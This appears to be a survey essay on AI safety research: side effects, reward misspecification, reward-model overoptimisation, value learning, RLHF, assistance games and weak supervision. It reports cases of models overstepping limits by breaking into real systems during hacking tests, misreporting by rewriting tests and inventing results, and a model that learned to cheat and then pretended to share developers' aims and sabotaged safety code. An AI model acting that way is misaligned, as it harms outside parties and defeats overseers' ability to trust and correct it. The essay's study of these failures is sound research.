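Engineers can also make the damage reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command did. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before. This achieves much of what the penalties were meant to achieve, because an agent that can undo its actions keeps its options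 open. It works whatever the agent's objective is, but it cannot reverse some harms, such as the leak of a password.

Side effects are therefore an active research area again, with new tests every few months. *VeriHarm-Bench*, published in November 2026, tests coding agents for "harmful success", in which the agent completes a harmless request but also does damage. Oversight methods such as Overman and Bayati's have partly absorbed the general penalty for impact. Neither SABENCH nor the filesystem uses such a penalty.

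### Security tests that reached real systems

The most serious recent cases came from tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

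Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic concluded that it had given too much weight to what the models said. It identified recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task", and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real.

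The evidence for both is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran the model from points within the incident and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model did stop during its own incident, once it realised the target was real. That may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it.

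These incidents are closer to Steinhardt's narrow goal than a broken vase is. The models were pursuing the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that they had other goals or tried to hide what they had done, but they harmed people outside the task. However, the models did not acquire great power, and the case is unusual because they had been told to break into a target. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. But Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

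### A car that blocks the on-ramp

An agent can also fail on the thing its objective is supposed to measure. Steinhardt returned to this problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). He and his coauthors trained agents on nine flawed objectives in four simulations: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They called each flawed objective a *proxy* and also scored each agent on a separate "true" reward.

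In one traffic simulation, an AI-controlled car joins a highway full of human drivers. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration, while the proxy reward replaces journey time with the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the on-ramp and stay there.

A simple example shows why this pays. Suppose there are ten cars, and if the last one merges they all travel at 50 miles an hour. The average is 50. If the last car stops and the other nine travel at 60, the average is

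$$\frac{9\times 60+0}{10}=54$$

In general, with $n$ cars, blocking the ramp raises the average whenever

$$v_{\text{merge}}<\frac{n-1}{n}\,v_{\text{free}}$$

where $v_{\text{merge}}$ is everyone's speed if the car merges and $v_{\text{free}}$ is the speed of the others if it does not. With ten cars, blocking pays if merging would slow traffic by more than 10 per cent. With 20 cars, 5 per cent is enough.

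Measuring journey time leads to a different result. A ten-mile trip takes 12 minutes at 50 miles an hour and 10 minutes at 60. If the blocked car waits $w$ minutes and then drives at 60, the average journey takes $10+w/10$ minutes, which is worse than 12 when the wait exceeds 20 minutes. The average speed at any moment doesn't depend on how long the car has been waiting.

The two objectives look interchangeable, and the flawed one, average speed, was not an obviously bad choice. In his talk *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) said he thought it was the simulator's default reward.

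More capable agents did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the decline was abrupt. The agents behaved acceptably up to a certain network size and switched to a different strategy beyond it. Pan and colleagues called this a *phase transition*. Longer training also lowered the true reward in the Atari game, and finer control over acceleration lowered it in traffic.

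Checking in advance that the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have been enough. The two were positively correlated in most of the cases, including some in which agents learned to exploit the difference between them. The correlation is measured on behaviour the agent has already shown, and training then changes that behaviour to raise the proxy score.

The count of five depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as misaligned, though many patients would prefer it. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counted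 as misaligned because it ignored the political cost of acting before the public could see a reason. The traffic results are harder to dispute, because no driver wants to wait on a ramp indefinitely.

Phase transitions complicate Steinhardt's plan to work up from easier problems to harder ones. An engineer who tested only small networks would have seen the car merge properly each time. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Each of the main detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

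In the 2023 talk, Steinhardt described similar behavior in language models. Models above roughly 10 billion parameters become more likely to tell users what the users already seem to believe. Smaller models did not do this.

### Whether a learned goal must be free of errors

Modern systems often learn their objective instead of receiving a hand-written one. Developers train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate an answer, and then train the main system to get high predicted ratings. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when this second step is taken too far. In Steinhardt's description of the pattern, the predicted rating keeps rising with more optimisation, while the score on the real goal rises at first and then falls.

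An invented example produces the same curve. Suppose 999 answers in 1,000 are ordinary. Their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the reward model rates them perfectly. The remaining answer is a trick, with a quality of 0 and a rating of 20. A system draws $n$ answers at random and gives the user the one with the highest rating. If none of the $n$ is a trick, the best has an average quality of $10n/(n+1)$. If any is, the user gets a trick. The average quality is therefore

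$$V(n)=0.999^n\times\frac{10n}{n+1}$$

| Answers drawn | Average rating of the chosen answer | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 3.7 |

Quality peaks at about 31 draws. With more draws, the system gets steadily better at finding the reward model's one mistake. The ratings keep rising, so anyone who watches only the ratings will miss the decline in quality.

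A LessWrong reader had raised a stronger form of this problem in 2015, in reply to Steinhardt's essay. The reader argued that a learned utility function is safe to maximise only if it has no errors anywhere. Even one error far from the training data is dangerous, because a powerful enough AI could eventually seek it out. The function must also correct the mistakes in its own training data. Learning algorithms in 2015 had average errors that grew when the data shifted slightly, but they would have to reach a worst-case error of zero. Amodei and colleagues gave a milder version a year later, warning that agents might exploit a learned reward function that had "pathologically high values" in even one direction.

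The example supports much of the objection. Its reward model is right about 99.9 per cent of answers, which would be excellent on any ordinary test, but maximising its ratings still leads to worthless answers. Average accuracy is the wrong measure of a reward model when a system searches for the answers it rates highest.

But the requirement of zero error is too strict. Let $U$ be the true utility and $\hat U$ the learned one, and suppose that they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $x^*$ is the truly best option and $\hat x$ is the one that looks best to the system, then

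$$U(\hat x)\;\ge\;\hat U(\hat x)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat U(x^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;U(x^*)-2\varepsilon$$

If the reward model is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every option, the system's choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best option available. Some large errors are harmless too. If the reward model gave the trick a rating of 5, a system choosing among many answers would almost never pick it. Errors are dangerous when they make a bad option look better than every good one the system can reach. Ruling these out is still far harder than achieving a low average error, because engineers have to know about options they have never seen.

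The objection also assumes that the system maximises without limit. In the example, a developer who stops at 30 draws gets 94 per cent of the best possible quality from the same faulty reward model. Jessica Taylor proposed a more general limit in 2016, which she called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the options in some familiar distribution, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No option then becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before, so for any harm $c(x)\ge 0$,

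$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(x)]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[c(x)]$$

In the example, picking from the top tenth of answers gives a trick 1 time in 100 and an average quality of about 9.4, while picking from the top thousandth gives a trick every time.

These limits have drawbacks. Finding the right stopping point requires some measurements of real quality, and those were scarce to begin with. A 1 per cent chance of a trick is tolerable if the trick only produces a poor answer, but not if it causes a catastrophe. A quantilizer also retains any dangers in the familiar distribution it draws from, and it gives up rare, excellent options along with rare, terrible ones.

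Combining reward models, another of the remedies from 2016, depends on the models making different mistakes. If two models each overrate one answer in 1,000, independently, and the system uses the lower of their ratings, both will overrate only one answer in a million. The top-rated of 1,000 answers then has an average quality of almost 10. Two models trained on the same ratings will probably share many of their mistakes, in which case the second adds little.

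The reader knew that Christiano was working on designs that tolerate some errors, but doubted that they would be worth the extra complexity. Results like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's make such designs look more worthwhile, since moderate optimisation of an imperfect objective improves real performance. These results don't rule out the reader's worry that much more powerful systems would search further and find errors that weaker ones miss.

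### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking became its own research program as developers trained language models on programming tasks that a computer can mark automatically. A model earns a reward when its program passes the tests, and changing the tests is often easier than fixing the program. METR reported in June 2025 that leading models were reward hacking in its evaluations. Some altered the tests or the scoring code, and others found the answer that the scoring program used for checking. Customers encounter this behavior too. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include agents that rewrote tests so that faulty code would pass and agents that made up test results.

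A model that learns to cheat in training may also start to behave badly in unrelated situations. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers described an experiment in which they gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat, and it also began, for instance, to pretend to share its developers' aims and to sabotage code for safety research. This resembles the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced by training models on insecure code, except that here the model discovered during training that cheating was rewarded.

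Ordinary safety training made that model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. Three other measures helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The last measure appears to work because a model that has permission to cheat does not learn that it is a system that breaks rules, but it does not stop the cheating.

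Anthropic's 2026 assessment shows mixed progress since then. The company had already reported faults like those in the hacking incidents. Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had used reckless means to search for user credentials. Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training. Biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it.

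In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took similar actions about 30 per cent of the time. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the developers had kept separate. But before doing harm, the newer models always wrote that the setting was simulated, which was true here, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

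Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company tightened its monitoring and test environments after the incidents. Anthropic has also renewed its efforts to find and remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. It expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models become more advanced.

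## Learning values from human behaviour

Steinhardt took mis-optimization seriously because he thought that an AI's capabilities are easier to improve than its values. His argument for this in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* has four steps:

1. An AI with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, so it can notice the mistake and correct it.
2. An AI with bad values need not make any wrong predictions, so the world may never reveal the mistake.
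3. Any correction of its values therefore has to come from people, whose guidance is indirect, incomplete and sometimes wrong.
4. Capabilities depend on knowledge, so they will improve more easily than values.

Steinhardt called this asymmetry fundamental, and not just a result of designers in 2015 writing nearly all objectives by hand. A simple model shows why. Suppose an AI predicts each observation $o_t$ using a model of the world with parameters $\theta$, and chooses its actions to maximise a utility function $U$. Its total prediction error is

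$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(o_t)$$

Training can reduce this error by changing $\theta$, but the error does not contain $U$. If an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips correctly predicts how many its factory will make, there is no error for training to correct.

The first step holds only for beliefs that the AI gets to test, so the AI can stay wrong about rare disasters. The second step applies to the values an AI acts on, but not to its beliefs about what people value, because those are ordinary beliefs about the world. A system that thinks people enjoy insults, for example, will mispredict their replies. "Learning values" can mean finding out what people care about or coming to pursue it, and only the latter lacks this kind of correction. The last step assumes that developers can make a system more capable without improving its values, which critics later disputed.

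### What a cake eater wants

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function $R$ from behaviour, was the only framework for value learning that Steinhardt named, and he called it "very nascent". Because people are inconsistent, most versions assume that they are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often but not always:

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}}$$

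Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in situation $s$, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The algorithm favours reward functions that make the observed actions likely. But the formula is a theory of how people decide, and if it is wrong, the inferred values can be wrong too.

Suppose someone says she wants to lose weight and eats cake every day. Let $c$ be her pleasure from a slice, $h$ the later harm to her weight, and $\delta$ the share of that harm she takes into account when she chooses. She eats the cake when $c>\delta h$. At least four explanations fit:

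| What she values | How she decides | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| $c=4$, $h=3$ | Counts later harm in full ($4>3$) | Bring her cake |
| $c=2$, $h=6$ | Counts later harm at a quarter ($2>1.5$) | Keep cake out of the house |
| $c=2$, $h=6$ | Wrongly believes cake is harmless ($2>0$) | Tell her the facts |
| $c=-2$, $h=6$ | Always picks what she likes least | Never offer cake |

Her own account does not settle the question, because she may say what she thinks others expect. More observations can help. If she has to order dessert a week ahead, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so the short-sighted woman in the second row discounts both and orders fruit. The woman in the first row still orders cake. But this test works only if the observer already knows what kind of short-sightedness to look for.

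Steinhardt and Owain Evans examined such mistakes in 2017. They still thought inverse reinforcement learning was promising, but warned that it can go wrong when its model of a person misrepresents what she can do, knows or is planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she likes walking.

Their main example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. A rational person who cared about the paper would write it on the first day. After six days in which she relaxed, an algorithm that assumed noisy rationality inferred with very high confidence that she did not care. When she finally did the work, it attributed her behaviour to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A second algorithm, which allowed for a tendency to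 overweight immediate costs, never reached that conclusion with confidence.

Predicting someone's behaviour more accurately does not necessarily identify her values more accurately. If she does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A theory that identifies her goal but gets a few details wrong can easily be less accurate. Steinhardt and Evans also described Bob, who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. An algorithm could predict his choice in any number of imagined situations, but this would not show that he values smoking. They suggested that choices people make after reflection might be a better guide, but did not know how to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm.

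### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an algorithm could infer if it already knew everything a person would do in every situation. They describe the person's complete behaviour, $\pi$, as the output of a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into actions:

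$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any reward function $R$, some planner $p$ produces exactly the observed behaviour $\pi$, because $p$ can ignore $R$ and always output $\pi$. The data therefore cannot rule out any values.

Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so for some small constant $k$,

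$$K(p,R)\ge K(\pi)-k$$

But some absurd pairs barely exceed this minimum. In one, the cake eater wants nothing and just acts as she does. In another, she always wants to do whatever she is doing, so no slice is ever a mistake. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward leaves behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a woman who pursues her goals from one who has the opposite goals and perfectly frustrates them.

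Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify human biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number has more effect on what people will pay for chocolate than on what they will pay for wine.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and lapses every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which cannot be derived from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone. Designers can build in such assumptions too. Even the weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed explanation. The practical difficulty is choosing assumptions that are accurate enough. Later theoretical work found that very mild errors in the model of a person can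 produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Asking people to compare

An alternative is to ask people which of two results they prefer. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues made this work for deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People can use this method to teach behaviour they can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

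Three processes run at once. An agent acts in a simulation, people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a neural network learns a reward function $\hat r$ from their choices. The agent then trains to increase the predicted reward, which produces new clips to compare. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the chance that a person prefers the first is

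$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}$$

Training chooses $\hat r$ to minimise the loss

$$-\sum\Big[\mu_1\log\hat P(1\succ 2)+\mu_2\log\hat P(2\succ 1)\Big]$$

over all the comparisons. Here $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=0$ if the person chose the first clip, the reverse if they chose the second, and both are one half for a tie. If the predicted totals are 3 and 1, the formula gives the first clip an 88 per cent chance. The loss is 0.13 if the person agrees and 2.13 if they do not, so surprising choices change the reward function most. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random.

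| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, failure on one |
| Backflips | 900, in under an hour | Consistent backflips with upright landings |
| Running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Succeeded much of the time |

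People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for computing. But the comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

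The formula for $\hat P$ again assumes that people are noisily rational, so the method still depends on a theory of how people choose. But it applies that theory to an easier case, because the cake eater can compare two imagined weeks when there is no slice in front of her. Her answer may be closer to what she wants on reflection than her behaviour at the table.

The two approaches are closely related. Christiano and colleagues described theirs as a special case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a person and a machine work towards a reward that only the person knows. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports that researchers generally formulate preference learning as an inverse reinforcement learning problem.

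### Language models and written constitutions

The method became known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, when it was applied to language models. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it to imitate good answers. Next, they have people compare its answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, and optimise the language model against the reward model. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Christiano and Schulman were co-authors.

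The final stage usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model $\pi_0$ that it started with. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, developers look for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved. The best possible $\pi$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

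If two answers start out equally likely, their ratings differ by 1, and $\lambda=0.5$, the higher-rated one becomes $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other. The penalty also limits how much the model can game the reward model.

Developers can also solve this equation for $\hat r$, which expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. They can then minimise the comparison loss directly, without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as *direct preference optimization*. Researchers are still developing such methods for other kinds of agents. For example, *SP3O* (2026) updates an agent directly from comparisons of short segments of its behaviour.

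In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI*, which replaced some of the human judgments with written principles. A model criticises its own answer using a principle and rewrites it, and developers train it on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human comparisons about harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness. Anthropic's early constitution was a list of short principles, some of which drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026, the company published a much longer constitution that explains why Anthropic wants the behaviour it describes.

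A constitution brings back the hand-written values that Steinhardt had wanted to replace, but in ordinary language. "Avoid needless harm" would have been useless as an objective for a program in 2015, but a language model can apply it because it has learned from human writing roughly what people mean by harm.

Neither comparisons nor constitutions define what a value is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most relied on preferences instead of defining values. It also warns that as models replace human judges, people may lose ways to contest the values that developers build in. Steinhardt's objection that people are often wrong about what they value applies to those who write a constitution as well as to paid raters.

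### Knowing values and acting on them

The success of language models supports an objection to Steinhardt's argument that several people had made. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Lempel interviewed Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. They summarise his view as being that machine learning already produces subtle behaviour that nobody can specify exactly, so systems that can recognise faces and fly helicopters might be expected to learn what people prefer too. Grace (2022) also used the example of faces in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*.

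In the interview, Garfinkel argued that developers cannot make a system capable first and give it goals later. If they reward a cleaning robot only for removing dust, it may tear open the cushions to find more, and nobody will sell it. They cannot build a useful robot without better ways of conveying what they want. This challenges the last step of Steinhardt's argument, since the lack of such methods would hold back capabilities too. But Garfinkel accepted that there might be an "unhappy valley", in which a system such as an AI city planner behaves well enough for people to use but has faults too subtle for them to notice.

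Matthew Barnett made a related argument about GPT-4 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He claimed that the model could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, and that this suggested human values are easier to specify than MIRI had thought. He stressed that he was not saying MIRI had believed AIs would fail to understand human values. The usual reply is that a system may understand what people value without caring about it. Barnett accepted this distinction and limited his claim to specification.

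Researchers had not always distinguished learning human values from internalising them. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) defended the claim that human values are harder to "learn and internalize" than most other concepts. Language models have learned the concepts well, but the evidence on whether they internalise them is much less encouraging. Claude Fable 5 excused price-fixing that it had called unethical, and Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in its hacking incident but mostly carried on.

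Those failures came from models that behave acceptably most of the time, so training does influence what they do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the concern that training produces a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high reward, and that these drives lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. Its author takes the concern seriously but is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about systems of intermediate capability.

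Steinhardt's asymmetry therefore still holds, but more narrowly. Training corrects a model when it predicts human writing badly, so the model learns what people value along with other facts about the world. But learning to predict text doesn't make a model act on those values. Developers have to train that behaviour separately, using the indirect and partly mistaken signals that Steinhardt described.

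### Assistance games

Some researchers still want machines to infer goals from behaviour, but with the person as an active partner. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), with support from FLI and other funders. In their setup, now called an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant has to work it out while helping.

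Uncertainty about what the cake eater wants gives the assistant a reason to ask. Suppose it assigns a 60 per cent chance to her wanting cake and a 40 per cent chance to her wanting help avoiding it. Bringing cake is worth 1 in the first case and $-2$ in the second, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. Without asking, bringing cake has an expected value of $0.6-0.8=-0.2$. If the assistant asks first and she answers truthfully, the expected value is $0.6-0.1=0.5$.

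These games are very hard to solve, because the robot has to plan for every goal the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the work by an exponential factor. In its solutions, the simulated person chose actions that taught the robot about the goal, and the robot interpreted them as teaching. But for years the example games had only about ten possible goals.

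In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a building task based on the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost reward. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the blueprint and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated partner, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179.

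Real participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant broke one misplaced block, the assistant often removed others like it. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to the game. The task also avoids the cake eater's problem, because the blueprint shows exactly what the person wants and nobody is tempted to build something else.

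Two papers from July 2026 advanced the theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated games in which the person's goal can change. Over time, the person and the assistant together earn a reward that approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most experts think are different are in fact the same. The guarantee assumes that the person also follows a prescribed algorithm and that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. Neither assumption would often hold for an assistant to a real person.

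In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identified a class of games in which a person can reveal the goal to a robot in a single action. When several first moves would serve the task equally well, the person picks the one that best signals the goal, and the robot expects this. The researchers tested the method on a simple block-building task.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the AI in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function a person has but assumes that she has one. The objection is strongest for people whose values are unsettled or conflict. It matters less for a task with a definite goal, such as building a house, where a utility function describes what the person wants well enough.

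Learning from human comparisons is clearly a research program, and Laidlaw and colleagues call RLHF and its variants part of the dominant way to train AI assistants. Research on assistance games is a much smaller program. It has recent results from Berkeley and Princeton and a demanding test, but assistance games have not replaced RLHF in commercial assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using assistance games to train language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it.

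Researchers still study inverse reinforcement learning as a technical field, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises theory on what happens when its model of the person is wrong. But it has stalled as a way to learn human values from everyday behaviour, which is how Steinhardt hoped to use it. The idea of inferring a reward function from people's choices carried over to learning from comparisons, but there people make the choices when a researcher asks them to judge.

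## Supervision that is scarce, indirect or mistaken

Comparisons, constitutions and assistance games all rely on people telling a machine what they want, and people can be wrong about that. In 2015, Steinhardt asked for research on weakly supervised learning, including "guaranteed recovery of indirectly observed parameters", to deal with such mistakes. A LessWrong reader searched for the term, found nothing that seemed to fit Steinhardt's use of it, and asked for a reference. Other researchers mostly used it for learning from cheap, noisy labels in tasks such as extracting facts from text.

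### What a recovery guarantee looks like

An old survey technique offers a simple example. A university wants to know what share $p$ of its students have cheated. Each student secretly draws a card, which says "answer truthfully" with probability 3/4 and "give the opposite answer" otherwise. No single answer proves anything about a student, but the expected share who say yes is

$$q=\tfrac34\,p+\tfrac14\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=2q-\tfrac12$$

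If 40 per cent say yes, about 30 per cent have cheated. Any error in $q$ doubles in $p$, so by Hoeffding's inequality the university needs four times as many answers as it would if students told the truth. To estimate $p$ within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence, it needs about 106,000 answers. Raghunathan, Frostig and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Indirect Supervision with Linear Moments*, used the same idea for statistical models with many hidden variables. They express the indirect observations as linear combinations of the quantities that determine the model, then solve for those quantities.

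The guarantee depends on students obeying their cards. Suppose 30 per cent have cheated and a third of those always say no, regardless of their card. Then only 32.5 per cent of students say yes, and the formula gives a cheating rate of 15 per cent. Surveying more students makes the university more confident in this figure without correcting it.

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt applied this point to learning what people value. Fitting a statistical model to enough data recovers a hidden variable if the model can represent the truth, but otherwise the result is biased however much data there is. In his example, a model infers how much shoppers like hot and cold drinks from what they buy, but has no data on the weather. It may attribute the taste for cold drinks to another factor that varies with temperature. It may also estimate the shoppers' preferences as closer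 together than they are, so that the unexplained purchases look like noise. Its predictions for that shop could still be good. Steinhardt suggested trusting a hidden variable only if it supports good predictions across many situations, including hypothetical ones, but he was unsure how to train a system on situations that nobody observes.

Human labels about values can go wrong in the same way. If 101 raters are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is almost never wrong. But if 60 per cent of people share a misconception, the majority vote of a random panel of 101 is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Polling more people does not correct a moral error that most of them share, such as accepting slavery.

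### Unreliable raters and a few trusted checks

Steinhardt worked on this theory himself. In June 2016, the month of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, considered $n$ workers who rate $n$ items. A fraction $\alpha$ of the workers are reliable, and the rest may do anything, including conspire. A manager can check a few items personally and wants to collect nearly all the good items, with at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of bad ones among them. If $\beta$ is the fraction of items that are good, then up to constants and logarithms it is enough to have

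$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\ \text{ratings per worker and}\ \ \frac{1}{\beta\epsilon^2}\ \text{checks by the manager}$$

Surprisingly, neither number grows with $n$, but they can still be large. If half the workers are reliable, half the items are good and the manager tolerates 10 per cent bad items, the formulas give 200 checks by the manager and 160,000 ratings per worker.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) covers a more general case, in which only a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is genuine. When half or more is fake, no method can find the right answer from the data alone, because the fake half might be an exact copy of the genuine half, shifted to one side. But an algorithm can produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close, and that one can then be identified using a few verified data points. The number of verified points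 needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. When estimating an average, the error is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\sigma$ measures how spread out the genuine data are, so with 10 per cent genuine data it is about $3.2\sigma$. The method works because fake points that resemble the genuine ones cannot move the answer far, and fake points that look very different form separate clusters.

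These guarantees are the kind the essay asked for, with explicit assumptions. Those assumptions fit a company that pays strangers to rate restaurants, since some of the strangers are honest and a manager can visit a few restaurants. They fit human values less well, because if nearly everyone shares a moral mistake, there may be no reliable fraction of people, and whoever verifies the sample probably makes the same mistake.

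Weak supervision became a practical way to label large datasets. Amodei and colleagues had pointed to DeepDive, a system in which users write rules that each produce many rough labels. Its successor, data programming, estimates the rules' accuracy from how often they agree, as with the three digit-reading programs, and then combines them. Companies use it in many products. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* that when the rules share mistakes, unlabelled data leaves a bias that does not shrink as the data grow.

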